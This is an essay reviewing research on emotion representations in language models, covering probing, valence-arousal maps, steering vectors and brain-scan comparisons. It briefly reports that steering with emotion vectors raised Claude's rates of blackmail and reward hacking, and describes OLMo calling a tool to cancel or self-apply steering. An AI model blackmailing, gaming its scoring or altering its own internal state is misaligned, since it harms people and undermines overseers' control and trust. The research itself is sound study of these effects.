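A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) that every layer updates. A comment of 20 tokens therefore gives 20 lists per layer, which researchers have to reduce to one. Choi and Weber average all of them. Others use only the last token's list, because these models process text from left to right and only the last token can draw on the whole text. But the model also uses that list to predict the next word, so it may reflect the upcoming text as well as the text so far.

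Choi and Weber took their texts from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 English Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They gave each model the comments, each with a shuffled list of the labels, and asked it to choose exactly one label per comment. They kept only the comments for which the model's answer matched the human label, and dropped emotions with fewer than 100 such comments. That left 20 categories for Gemma-2-9B and 16 for Mistral-7B, counting neutral.

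The distance between two emotions at a given layer was a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart. The classifier was trained on 80% of the comments, with equal numbers for each emotion, and tested on the rest. Multidimensional scaling then turned each layer's table of distances into a map.

On the maps of both models, joy, love and gratitude lie close together, and so do sadness, anger and disgust. Neutral comments sit between the two groups, at the point of a V. For the human side of the comparison, Choi and Weber used ANEW, a standard list of English words with average human ratings of valence and arousal, which covers 17 of the 28 categories. After Procrustes alignment, the match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including the last 14. (Mistral's map has only 16 categories, so its comparison must have left out at least one of the 17 words or used filled-in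 distances for it.)

We would expect about two significant layers in each model by chance. But neighbouring layers share much of their content, since each one only updates the lists it receives, so 36 significant layers count as far fewer than 36 independent confirmations.

Choi and Weber also found significant alignment across all layers when they used cosine distances between average activations instead of classifiers. The choice of mapping method mattered more, at least for Mistral, where UMAP, which prioritises keeping near neighbours together, gave only 10 significant layers (compared with 41 for Gemma). They repeated the analysis on the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found a match in 34 of its 80 layers, mostly later ones. Two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, labelled too few comments correctly to be analysed.

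### The comments left out of the map

In the study, Gemma chose the human label for about 19.4% of the comments, Mistral for 13.7% and Llama-3-70B for 21.3%. Random guessing among the 28 labels would give 3.6%. Each map is therefore based on roughly a fifth of the comments or fewer.

The comments Mistral labelled correctly were probably the easiest ones. They included 1,048 expressing love and 670 expressing gratitude, but only 31 expressing caring. If nearly all the gratitude comments contain the word "thanks", a classifier can separate them from the rest by that word alone. Using only correctly labelled comments may also make emotions look more distinct than they are. Every comment labelled "joy" on the map is one for which the model was about to answer "joy", so the classifier could be detecting that answer.

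Activations for comments that the models labelled wrongly lay closer to the boundary between the human label and the model's label than those for correctly labelled comments. They were slightly nearer the human label in early layers and slightly nearer the model's wrong answer in late layers, so the early layers contained some information about the emotion that the answer did not reflect. Choi and Weber used these distances to predict whether an answer was right, with 77.6% accuracy for Gemma and 85.7% for Mistral. This is a modest gain over always predicting "wrong", which would have scored 69.4% and 82.2%.

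A better way to check the selection problem is to build the map from all the comments, regardless of how the model would have answered. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with the same collection in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They grouped comments by human label, averaged the last token's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They then found the directions along which the 27 emotions differed most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction with the largest differences correlated with valence at up to 0.89, so valence appears in the layers even when comments aren't selected for correct answers.

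The evidence for arousal is weaker. In Llama, no single direction correlated with it above 0.54. Sun and colleagues raised this to 0.87 by combining several directions, and reached 0.79 in Qwen3-8B and 0.81 in Qwen3-14B. But with several directions, it is easy to fit 27 emotions well. When they applied the fitted Llama axes to 44,728 English words with human ratings, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the gap to missing context, since a word on its own often doesn't indicate how activated someone is. That is plausible, but an arousal axis overfitted to the 27 emotions would also do badly on new words.

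### How much valence and arousal leave out

A significant match with valence and arousal also leaves open how much of a layer's emotion structure these two scales describe. Choi and Weber measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the distances are spread over:

participation ratio = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

where λₖ is the spread along dimension k. For the four-emotion rectangle of joy, calm, anger and sadness, the spread is 16 for valence and 4 for arousal, so the ratio is 400/272, or about 1.5. The ratio for Gemma was about 17, and for Mistral between about 9 and 14. If 17 dimensions had equal spread, any two of them would account for only 12% of it. The two-dimensional maps therefore leave out most of the variation in the distances.

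But this doesn't mean Gemma makes 17 separate distinctions between emotions. The highest possible ratio for 20 categories is 19, which occurs when all are equally far apart. Using accuracy as distance pushes the ratio towards 19, because accuracy can't exceed 1 and Gemma's averaged more than 0.9 in every layer, so most pairs must have had similar distances. The test sets were also small. For the rarest emotion, with 101 comments, the classifier was tested on about 40, so one extra mistake would change the distance by 0.025. This noise adds spread in every direction.

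Choi and Weber attribute much of the spread to noise and to variation unrelated to the task, and instead ask whether any dimension stands out from the rest. In 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the largest dimension was significantly more prominent than the next, and they interpret this largest dimension as a valence-like axis. No comparable result identifies an arousal axis. To find out whether the remaining dimensions are also human-like, researchers would have to compare the whole table with human similarity judgments, such as those Kwon and colleagues collected for 57 emotion concepts.

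### Trees of emotion words

Some psychologists describe emotions as a hierarchy, with broad emotions such as joy branching into specific ones such as optimism. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for this hierarchy in Llama 3.1. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 short situations, added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each, and recorded the probability Llama gave each of 135 emotion words as the next word.

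For every pair of words, the researchers multiplied the two probabilities in each situation and added up the products. Suppose there are only two words, joy and optimism, and two situations. Joy has a probability of 0.6 in the first situation and 0.8 in the second, while optimism has 0.3 and 0. The score for the pair is 0.18. Optimism's score with itself is 0.09 and joy's is 1.00, so the totals are 0.27 for optimism and 1.18 for joy. The pair's score makes up 67% of optimism's total but only 15% of joy's. Optimism therefore becomes a branch of joy if 67% is above a threshold the researchers set.

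GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced no meaningful tree of emotions. In Llama models, the trees grew larger and deeper as model size increased from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters, and their groupings increasingly resembled a hierarchy that psychologists derived in 1987 from people's judgments.

The groupings in this result are more interesting than the direction of each branch, which depends only on how common the words are. Both percentages have the same numerator, so the word with the larger total always becomes the parent. A model that often answered "joy" and rarely "optimism" in the same kinds of situation would place "optimism" under "joy" even if it did not represent optimism as a kind of joy. Larger models may also get bigger trees partly because they give more probability to rare emotion words.

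These trees also come from output probabilities rather than layer activations, so they still describe the model's answers, though in more detail than a single rating does.

The study helps to interpret the low scores on Reddit comments. In a related test, the largest Llama chose the intended emotion word out of 135 only 15.2% of the time, but it chose a word from the right one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. Most of its mistakes were therefore within the right group, such as taking one kind of sadness for another. Many of Gemma's and Mistral's mistakes on those comments may have been similar.

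### Emotion over the course of a story

A Reddit comment captures emotion at one moment, but emotion in a story changes from sentence to sentence. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes in Llama 3.1 8B. After each sentence of a short story, they asked the model to rate the story so far from 0 to 10, separately for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures there and rescues them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell, the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures, and both changes reversed at the end.

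Bigelow and colleagues then gave the model the stories without any questions and recorded the last token's activations after each sentence. A linear formula applied to layer 9 predicted the ratings that the model gave when asked, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for a control set of six arbitrary concepts. This is evidence that the emotional information is present even when nobody has mentioned emotion. The quality of the prediction is harder to judge, because a formula that always predicted the average rating might also have a small error if the ratings varied little.

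The study also compares a model's ratings with its internal activations. The researchers made a map from each and measured the distances between the six emotions on both maps. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.92, and the distances on the map from the model's ratings correlated at 0.93 with distances from human valence and arousal ratings.

These figures are high, but six emotions give only 15 distances. Valence alone could again explain much of the match, since the maps put happiness and surprise in one group and the four unpleasant emotions in the other. Even the arbitrary concepts, which have no clear structure to share, gave a correlation of 0.71 between the two maps. One likely reason is that both maps describe the same sentences, the ones the model had rated highest on each concept. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Llama's ratings of these six emotions are entirely disconnected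 from how its layers arrange them.

### Straight axes and curved layouts

Researchers describe the shape of this structure in ways that seem to conflict. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a straight direction in its activations, and moving along it means more of the concept. The success of simple linear formulas, in the story study and elsewhere, fits this view. But *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post about the story study by the same researchers at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes emotions as lying along a curved structure and a story as tracing a winding path over it.

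Valence can be readable along a straight direction even if the emotions are arranged in a curve. Similarly, a V drawn on paper is bent, but a ruler laid across the page still measures how far left or right each point is.

Choi and Weber tested for curvature with Isomap, a method that measures distance along a chain of near neighbours instead of in a straight line. When they reduced the emotions to one dimension, Isomap preserved neighbours better than ordinary scaling did, by a median of 0.16 for Gemma and 0.13 for Mistral on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect this if Isomap had straightened out a V-shaped arrangement of emotions. With two or more dimensions, the two methods differed by less than 0.03, so a flat map represents the emotions about as well as a curved one.

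Choi and Weber also calculated the ratio of distance along the chains to straight-line distance. The middle 80% of ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. They conclude that the structure is modestly curved but close enough to flat for linear methods to work. The ratios seem to be weaker evidence of curvature than the one-dimensional result. If emotions are all about equally far apart, any two without a direct link are at least two steps apart, which gives a ratio near 2 even without curvature. And a path along a surface can't be shorter than the straight line, so Mistral's ratios below 1 must come from approximations in the method.

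Sun and colleagues report a circle like Russell's instead of a V. They measure circularity by dividing the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, which would give infinity for a perfect circle. The values are 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so only Llama's layout is clearly more like a ring than a disc.

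Both studies used GoEmotions, so the difference between the circle and the V may also come from their methods. Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral average, left neutral off the map, and chose axes that fitted valence and arousal ratings. Choi and Weber kept neutral as a point, which forms the tip of the V, and used the two largest dimensions regardless of what they represented. The curved maps in the Goodfire study come from UMAP, which is designed to follow curved shapes and does not reliably preserve long distances, so their curves are weak evidence about the true shape.

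### Early and late layers

The studies also differ on where in a network the human-like structure appears. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) traced colour, pitch, taste and emotion through the layers of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. They used bare prompts, such as asking the model to describe the person who is feeling afraid, and compared each layer's distances with human data using RSA and Procrustes alignment.

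Emotion's resemblance to human ratings stayed fairly stable after its peak, unlike that of colours, pitches and tastes. Colours formed a ring much like the human colour wheel, but only in part of the network. In most of the models, the resemblance was weak in the early layers, peaked before or around the middle and then faded, although in Qwen it briefly recovered before fading again. Pitches formed an arc that later layers distorted, and the human-like arrangement of tastes appeared early and degraded quickly.

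Singh and Chopra suggest that colour structure fades because later layers specialise in the task at hand, which for a language model is choosing the next word. That could also explain why emotion lasts. When a model is asked to describe a frightened person, the words it chooses depend heavily on the person's fear, so the last layers still need that information.

But the comparison between emotion and the other domains is uneven. For colour, pitch and taste, the human data came from experiments on how similar or confusable the stimuli were. For emotion, Singh and Chopra calculated cosine distances from ANEW's ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, and these distances depend on where each scale's zero is. The prompts also named the emotion, so the maps may show how the models represent emotion words more than how they infer an emotion from a situation.

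van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, avoided naming the emotion. They were trying to reproduce, in open models, a result that Anthropic had reported for its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, under instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. The researchers ran both sets of stories through both models and averaged the activations for each emotion. They then removed the directions that explained half of the variation among 40 neutral texts.

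This left one vector per emotion at each layer. The researchers correlated the direction of greatest variation among the 171 vectors with human valence ratings, and the direction of second-greatest variation with arousal ratings. The table gives the highest correlation for each combination, with its layer.

| | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Valence in Apertus-8B | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.76 (layer 31) |
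| Valence in Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.83 (layer 16) |
| Arousal in Apertus-8B | 0.21 (layer 1) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Arousal in Gemma-4-E4B | 0.20 (layer 40) | 0.43 (layer 36) |

The valence correlations are close to the 0.81 reported for Claude, while the arousal correlations are well below its 0.66. With 171 emotions, the best of several dozen layers could reach a correlation near 0.2 by chance, so the Apertus stories give little evidence of arousal. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, and van der Ben and colleagues suggest these may contain more cues to arousal. If so, some of the weak arousal results in such studies may be due to the texts rather than the models.

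The correlation with valence peaked at very different depths in the two models. In Apertus, it was close to zero up to layer 17 of 32 and then rose steeply. In Gemma, it was high in the earlier layers and then dropped sharply. With Gemma's own stories, it fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17.

A single layer is unlikely to erase most of what a network represents about pleasantness, or valence. van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors stayed similar across layers, with a CKA of at least 0.73 between any two, and inferred that the information about valence survives. They used raw CKA, so this check is not very strict. Most likely, some other difference between the vectors became slightly larger than valence at layer 17, which would have moved valence to the second or third direction, where the researchers did not look for it.

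Something similar may explain the early layers of Apertus. From layer 2 to layer 8, its valence correlation on its own stories stayed between 0.0151 and 0.0154. Such steady values suggest that one large component unrelated to valence dominated these layers, so valence could still have been present in smaller components.

This would also help to reconcile the studies. Choi and Weber used classifiers, which can use any direction that separates two emotions, and found a human-like arrangement in most layers of an earlier Gemma model. A method that checks only the direction of greatest variation will miss valence wherever something else varies more. But the studies also used different models, texts and prompts, so researchers would need to apply both methods to the same model and stories to tell how much of the disagreement about depth comes from the models themselves.

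## Tests of whether models use their emotion representations

If a classifier can predict valence from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about valence, but the model may not use it. Suppose a layer has separate signals for cliffs, snakes and hospital letters. A researcher could train a classifier to detect frightening comments very well by adding up these signals, even if no later part of the network combines them. The model may then lack a concept of fear even though the classifier has one in a minimal sense.

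Researchers test what the model uses mainly by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model processes a text:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the activation, a list of numbers, for one token at one layer, v is the emotion vector and α is the strength. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, valence and arousal, and a joyful comment was at (2, 1). With v = (−1, 0) and α = 4, the comment would move to (−2, 1), the position of anger in the earlier example. If the model then continued the comment angrily, that would be evidence that its output depends on that direction.

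The vector is usually a difference between averages, such as the average activations for angry texts minus those for neutral ones. Researchers also have to choose where to add it. Sun and colleagues added theirs at every layer and every token, while Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used only the middle layer of each model. The choice matters because the valence direction can change from layer to layer. Using Apertus-8B's own stories, van der Ben and colleagues found that the valence directions of any two of its layers had a cosine similarity of at most 0.49, where 1 would mean the same direction. A vector taken from one layer might therefore have little effect in another.

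*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) compares three strengths of steering with no steering, using 80 scenarios for each of eight emotions, and reports that stronger steering made the responses more emotional. Comparison with an unsteered baseline does not show whether a different vector would have had the same effect. Testing this requires random vectors of the same length, and preferably also vectors for unrelated concepts such as size or speed.

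### Emotion vectors in Claude

The best-known steering study of emotion is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. This is the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that van der Ben and colleagues set out to reproduce. Its 171 emotion vectors came from stories that never name the emotion. (The number 171 is the length of the researchers' list of emotions, so it doesn't tell us how many emotions Claude distinguishes.)

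Leaving the emotion's name out of the stories prevents the vector from simply representing that word. But stories about grief often contain funerals, so a vector built from them may partly represent funerals. One test in the study addresses this problem by changing only the dose of a drug in the prompt, which changes the danger while keeping the topic, the tone and nearly all the words the same. If a fear vector becomes more active as the dose becomes dangerous, a reaction to medical vocabulary can't explain the increase.

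That test still only involves reading activations. In steering experiments, van der Ben and colleagues report that adding the vectors changed Claude's preferences and raised its rates of blackmail and of reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored. These outcomes are more informative than a change of tone. If adding an anger vector makes the text angrier, the vector may have affected only word choice. Blackmail involves a decision about what to do, which a preference for angry words would not obviously produce.

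Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" but do not claim that Claude feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) acknowledges this but disputes whether the label fits. Outsiders cannot easily check the causal evidence because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights or, according to van der Ben and colleagues, the study's code. Their replication in open models did not include steering, which they list as the most direct next step.

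### Control of emotional tone

Most steering studies of open models have measured the emotion of the text the model writes. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with sparse autoencoders. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations using many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that each feature is easier to interpret than a single unit.

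For each of 26 emotions, Wu and colleagues selected up to ten closely associated words, such as "joyful" for joy, and collected every feature these words activated. They did this separately in English and Chinese. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave an English emotion space of 8,249 features and a Chinese one of 7,947.

When they reduced these spaces to three dimensions, all three correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal. This is weak evidence about the model's own layout, because the method also used the emotion labels to arrange the words. Words for joy tend to have similar valence, and they would have ended up near one another partly because they shared a label.

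In a second test, which did not use the labels in this way, Wu and colleagues predicted people's ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the features. Features in both emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the complete set did, and better than features in neither. A formula trained on English words also predicted ratings of Chinese words, and the reverse, though less accurately. Valence was again easier to predict than arousal.

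So some of what Gemma and Llama represent about pleasantness is common to both languages. It is less clear whether the selected features are specific to emotion. The English "emotion space" contains about half of the roughly 16,000 features in the dictionary for this Gemma layer. The features outside both spaces may predict poorly because they seldom respond to single words of any kind. A fairer comparison would use a space built the same way from words for tools and furniture.

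For steering, Wu and colleagues used only some of the features they had found. For example, they combined 45 of the 986 features in Gemma's English fear space into a fear vector. They then had the models write one sentence for each of 400 neutral words, such as "conduct", at steering strengths from 0 to 20. As the strength rose, a separate classifier trained to recognise six basic emotions gave the target emotion a higher score and the other emotions generally lower ones. The lower scores are weak evidence that the steering was precise if the classifier's scores add up to a fixed total, as they usually do, because a rise in one must then lower the rest.

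The examples for subtler emotions are mixed. When Wu and colleagues asked Gemma about a moving painting and steered it towards anger, it wrote "This isn't art, it's an insult!" But when they steered its answer about a sold-out product towards amusement, it wrote "Disappointed, but trying to stay optimistic. Maybe they'll restock!" This is more pleasant than its unsteered answer but hardly amused, so the amusement vector may have worked mainly as a vector for positive valence. They acknowledge that expressing all 26 emotions accurately and with nuance remains difficult, especially at high steering strengths.

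Sun and colleagues steered directly along valence and arousal. They used the plane in which they had found emotions arranged roughly in a circle, with axes fitted to the model's ratings of 27 emotion words. For 130 neutral prompts, they added vectors in 12 evenly spaced directions around the plane, at 45 strengths. Automatic tools scored the resulting text on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how scores at the greatest strength differed from those of the unsteered text.

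| Direction of steering | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | Negligible | −0.16 |

The valence effect is large and nearly symmetrical. Steering along arousal left valence unchanged, as expected if the two axes are separate. But steering towards pleasantness raised arousal almost exactly as much as steering towards arousal did. Sun and colleagues point out that people tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing, so some increase is natural. The same tendency produces the V-shaped layout. If the layout were a perfect circle, text could become much more pleasant without becoming more arousing, which did not happen in this experiment.

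Steering along these axes also changed how often the models refused requests. Sun and colleagues suggest that words such as "sorry" and "sure" lie in different regions of the plane, so steering makes these words more or less likely. If they are right, a valence vector can change what a model does without changing how it evaluates the situation. This is a serious alternative explanation for many steering results, including some that look like emotional decisions.

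### What else a vector can carry

A vector computed from two sets of texts contains everything that differs between them on average. If the angry texts are also ruder, more political and more heavily capitalized, the vector includes those differences too. Steering a model with it may then produce angry text for reasons that have little to do with a representation of anger.

One remedy is to keep emotion words out of the input texts. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does this and guides the model to express different emotions in its responses. According to its summary, any difference in activations must then come from the model's emotion mechanism. This seems too strong, because the guidance still differs between conditions. Being told to sound angry might activate an angry writing style as well as the concept of anger.

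Another remedy is to extract the vector from a different kind of material. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* extracts emotion vectors from a model's activations for images and adds them at the positions where the model processes an image. In three models, adding and subtracting an emotion's vector moved the model's prediction of that emotion in opposite directions. Random vectors of the same length also shifted some predictions, but they didn't produce this selective reversal. A vector extracted from images can't encode a writing style, though it could encode darkness or the presence of a face.

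Large additions can also damage the model's processing in general. Choi and Weber steered along an axis from joy to anger and had three raters judge the results without knowing which was which. All three agreed that the tone had shifted as intended, but while the text steered toward joy stayed fluent, the text steered toward anger became garbled profanity. An automatic classifier might well score such text very high for anger, so a study that reports only emotion scores can make a broken model look well controlled.

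A representation that can produce a behaviour may not be one the model normally relies on. Adding a fear vector may make a model write about danger, but only by pushing its activations into a region that ordinary texts never reach. Another experiment is to remove the fear direction while the model reads about a bear outside a tent. If the model then recommended going out to look, the fear direction would be part of how it normally produces its advice. If the advice stayed the same, the model would have another way to produce it, such as an association between bears and danger learned from many training texts.

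### Choices between places with identical descriptions

The most careful of these experiments addresses the objection that steering only changes words. Berg and Kaiser tested seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to see whether a valence vector affects a later choice when the text in the model's context is identical.

The researchers first had a model describe two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each without steering. They then had the model process the finished text again, adding the valence vector only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

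The steering can affect this choice because of the model's cache. As a language model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later tokens draw on them. Two runs over the same words can therefore leave different stored results. Berg and Kaiser measured the choice as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

If the model gives both names the same probability, m is 0. If the steered zone is one and a half times as likely as the other, m is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The researchers compared m with its value for the same text without steering, which removes the effect of any preference for a particular name or description.

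In five of the seven models, a vector with more positive valence made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and one with more negative valence made it less likely. The effect was weak or inconsistent in the other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In OLMo-2-32B, the model studied most closely, random vectors of the same length had effects near zero on average. In the five models with a clear effect, vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects than the valence vectors.

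Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown one on the original question. This is strong evidence that the vector doesn't simply make the zone's name easier to produce, since that would have shifted both answers in the same direction. The wording of the descriptions doesn't explain the effect either, because the effect remained when the model's descriptions were empty and the conversation contained only the names of the zones.

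These models therefore use something about valence when they choose, but the vector seems to represent whether a place is good or bad, rather than how the model fared there. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a woman called Maya made them, steering her visits shifted the model's choice about as much as steering the model's own visits had, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. Steering also shifted the model's predictions about someone who had never been to either zone.

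Versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training give a rare example of a representation that exists before the model makes much use of it. The valence vectors from these versions pointed in nearly the same direction, but the hidden effect on choice was close to zero in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The effect appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. A researcher who only decoded valence could easily have concluded that the base and finished models used it alike.

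In a final experiment, OLMo could call a tool that cancelled the steering, though the instructions did not explain what the steering did. It called the tool in about 35% of rounds with the full negative vector, 21% with half of it, 4% to 5% with positive vectors and 7% with random ones. A second tool let OLMo give itself positive steering. It used this tool in 13.5% of conversations when steering had been imposed and 10% when none had, a difference that was not significant. Berg and Kaiser say it remains unclear whether any experience accompanies these states.

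The experiment's main limitation for studying emotion concepts is that its vector combines four pleasant states, including relief and serenity, and four unpleasant ones, including dread and weariness, into a single direction. It tests whether models use valence, but it can't show whether they use finer distinctions, such as the one between dread and weariness, which are most of what makes a human-like map interesting.

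### Testing a direction and testing a geometry

Even a perfect set of steering results for single emotions would leave the map itself untested. Suppose xᵢ and xⱼ are the positions of two emotions, and a researcher adds the same vector to both:

(xᵢ + αv) − (xⱼ + αv) = xᵢ − xⱼ

The difference between them is unchanged, so every distance at that layer is unchanged too. Steering slides the whole map along without altering its shape. (Later layers may then distort it, but the researcher has not chosen how.)

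Steering could work with almost any arrangement in which the emotions are separate, including one nothing like ours. If 27 emotions all lay equally far apart, joy would be no closer to amusement than to disgust, but adding the direction from neutral to joy could still make text joyful. Choi and Weber conclude from their joy and anger results that the geometric structure they found is functionally meaningful. Those results support the claim for one direction, but not for the V shape or the distances among the other emotions.

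To test a geometry, a researcher has to change the relations among items and predict the result. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, did this with a task unrelated to emotion. A model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", answers left or right, and is told whether it was correct. Later, without warning, the correct answers for all four words reverse. A model that infers from its first mistake that the rule has changed can answer the other three words correctly, while one that treats each word separately has to make a mistake on every word.

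Parallel movement should help here. Suppose "baf" sits at (0, 0) under the first rule and (0, 1) under the second, while "teq" sits at (3, 0) and (3, 1). The change of rule moves both words in the same direction, so whatever the network has learned to do about that movement for "baf" also works for "teq". If "teq" moved to (4, 0) instead, what the network learned from "baf" would not apply to it. Zeng and Wang found that these movements were closer to parallel in sessions where models made the inference.

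That finding is a correlation, like those in most of the emotion studies. Zeng and Wang then trained models on the geometry alone, without practice at predicting the task's text. They sorted the activations by rule, response and outcome, and penalised the model when changing one of these moved the activations in a direction that depended on the other two. The share of sessions in which models made the inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first trial that required it rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Ordinary training on sequences from the task worked better, with models making the inference in 76.1% of sessions.

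Constraining only the lower layers improved accuracy by 0.048, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, while constraining the higher layers improved it by 0.206. This difference makes it unlikely that the gain came from extra training alone.

The experiment still does not isolate the effect of geometry. To compute the penalty, the researchers had to tell the training procedure which rule was in force on each trial, so the models may have learned a clearer representation of the rule as well as a parallel one. A useful control would give the training procedure the same information but reward an arrangement in which the two rules are easy to tell apart and the movements are not parallel. Even so, the study tests geometry much more directly than adding a vector does.

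No one seems to have published an equivalent experiment for emotion. The closest is a second test by Choi and Weber. If emotions lie along a V with neutral at its point, the natural path from a pleasant emotion to an unpleasant one passes through neutral, so they compared steering straight to the target with steering towards neutral first. For negative emotions, the detour produced better-formed words, but human raters did not find the text more coherent. For positive emotions, it weakened the effect. Choi and Weber call the result suggestive but inconclusive, and the test covers only one feature of the map in any case.

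Many studies already record how steering towards one emotion changes others, and researchers could use these side effects to test whether the closeness of two emotions' representations affects the model's behaviour. If it does, steering towards fear should raise anxiety more than it raises disgust, and in general the side effects should be larger between emotions whose representations are closer. The test would require steering vectors of equal length and a separate measure of each emotion, so that a rise in one did not automatically lower another.

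In a test closer to Zeng and Wang's, a researcher could train a model on an invented fact about one emotion, for instance that people in a fictional country wear blue when they feel guilt, and then ask the model what they wear when they feel shame or pride. If the model relies on its emotion geometry, it should answer "blue" more often for shame than for pride. The researcher could then train a second copy with a penalty that pushes its representations of guilt and shame apart, without changing what it knows about either emotion, and teach it the same fact. If the second copy answered "blue" for shame less often than the first, that would be evidence that the distance between the two representations affects what the model does.

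## Comparison with brain activity

Most of these comparisons judge models against people's self-reports, usually on rating scales. If the scales distort how people arrange emotions, a model could reproduce the distorted ratings without arranging emotions as people do. Du and colleagues think such distortions may explain why models of emotion built from self-reports predict only a little of the brain activity that emotional material evokes, a shortfall they call the behaviour-neural gap.

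The study therefore used brain scans as a second human standard. Its 2025 version reported that the multimodal model's map, computed from its odd-one-out choices, matched the scans better than people's ratings did. If this result and the explanation for it are correct, researchers who score models against ratings have been using the poorer of the two standards.

### The recordings

Horikawa and colleagues used functional MRI to scan five people as they watched the Cowen and Keltner clips over 61 runs of 7 to 10 minutes. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind the activity of nerve cells. The scanner measured each voxel, a small block of the brain, every two seconds. To get one number per voxel for each clip, the researchers shifted the recording by four seconds to allow for the lag and averaged over the clip.

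The "self-report" ratings came from the American raters in the 2017 study, not from the five viewers who were scanned. If a viewer was amused by a clip that disgusted most raters, the ratings would predict that viewer's brain activity badly, however well the raters used the scales. This mismatch may explain some of the behaviour-neural gap. But it can't explain why a model would do better than the ratings, because the model had no information about the five viewers either.

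### Predicting the activity of each voxel

One way to compare a map with a brain is voxel-wise encoding, which predicts a voxel's response to a clip from the clip's position on the map:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

The x values are the clip's 30 numbers, and the w values are weights the researcher estimates separately for each voxel. If a voxel has a weight of 0.5 for a fear component, −0.2 for an amusement component and zero for the rest, its predicted response to a clip with 2 on fear and 1 on amusement is 0.8.

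Du and colleagues chose the weights that minimised

Σ(measured − predicted)² + λ · Σwₖ²

over four fifths of the clips. The second term penalises large weights, which would otherwise fit noise. They then predicted the responses to the remaining fifth, repeated this until they had a prediction for every clip, and correlated the predictions with the measurements.

Horikawa and colleagues had already used the same approach to compare human ratings on 34 categories with ratings on 14 scales. They counted a voxel as significantly predicted if the correlation was above 0.111, which corresponds to little more than 1% of the variation in its responses. Low values are normal for single voxels because their signals are noisy. The categories predicted 73% more voxels than the scales did, and adding the scales to the categories increased the number by only 1.8%. The categories also did better in 368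 of 370 brain regions, including most of the subcortical ones, where many researchers would expect valence and arousal to matter most.

Part of this lead comes from there being 34 categories and only 14 scales. In a related test, the researchers predicted a clip's ratings from the brain activity and used them to decide which of two clips the person had watched. They were right 81.9% of the time with all 34 categories, 75.4% with random sets of 14 categories and 68.7% with the 14 scales, so about half of the lead remains when the numbers are equal. The brain data therefore support a category-like structure, at least for clips that Cowen and Keltner had collected by category.

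### Comparing geometries across the brain

Encoding models are a weak test of geometry because their weights can stretch or shrink each component of the map. A map that exaggerated arousal tenfold could predict a voxel's activity about as well as one with the right proportions. Du and colleagues therefore relied mainly on searchlight RSA, which compares distances without reweighting the components.

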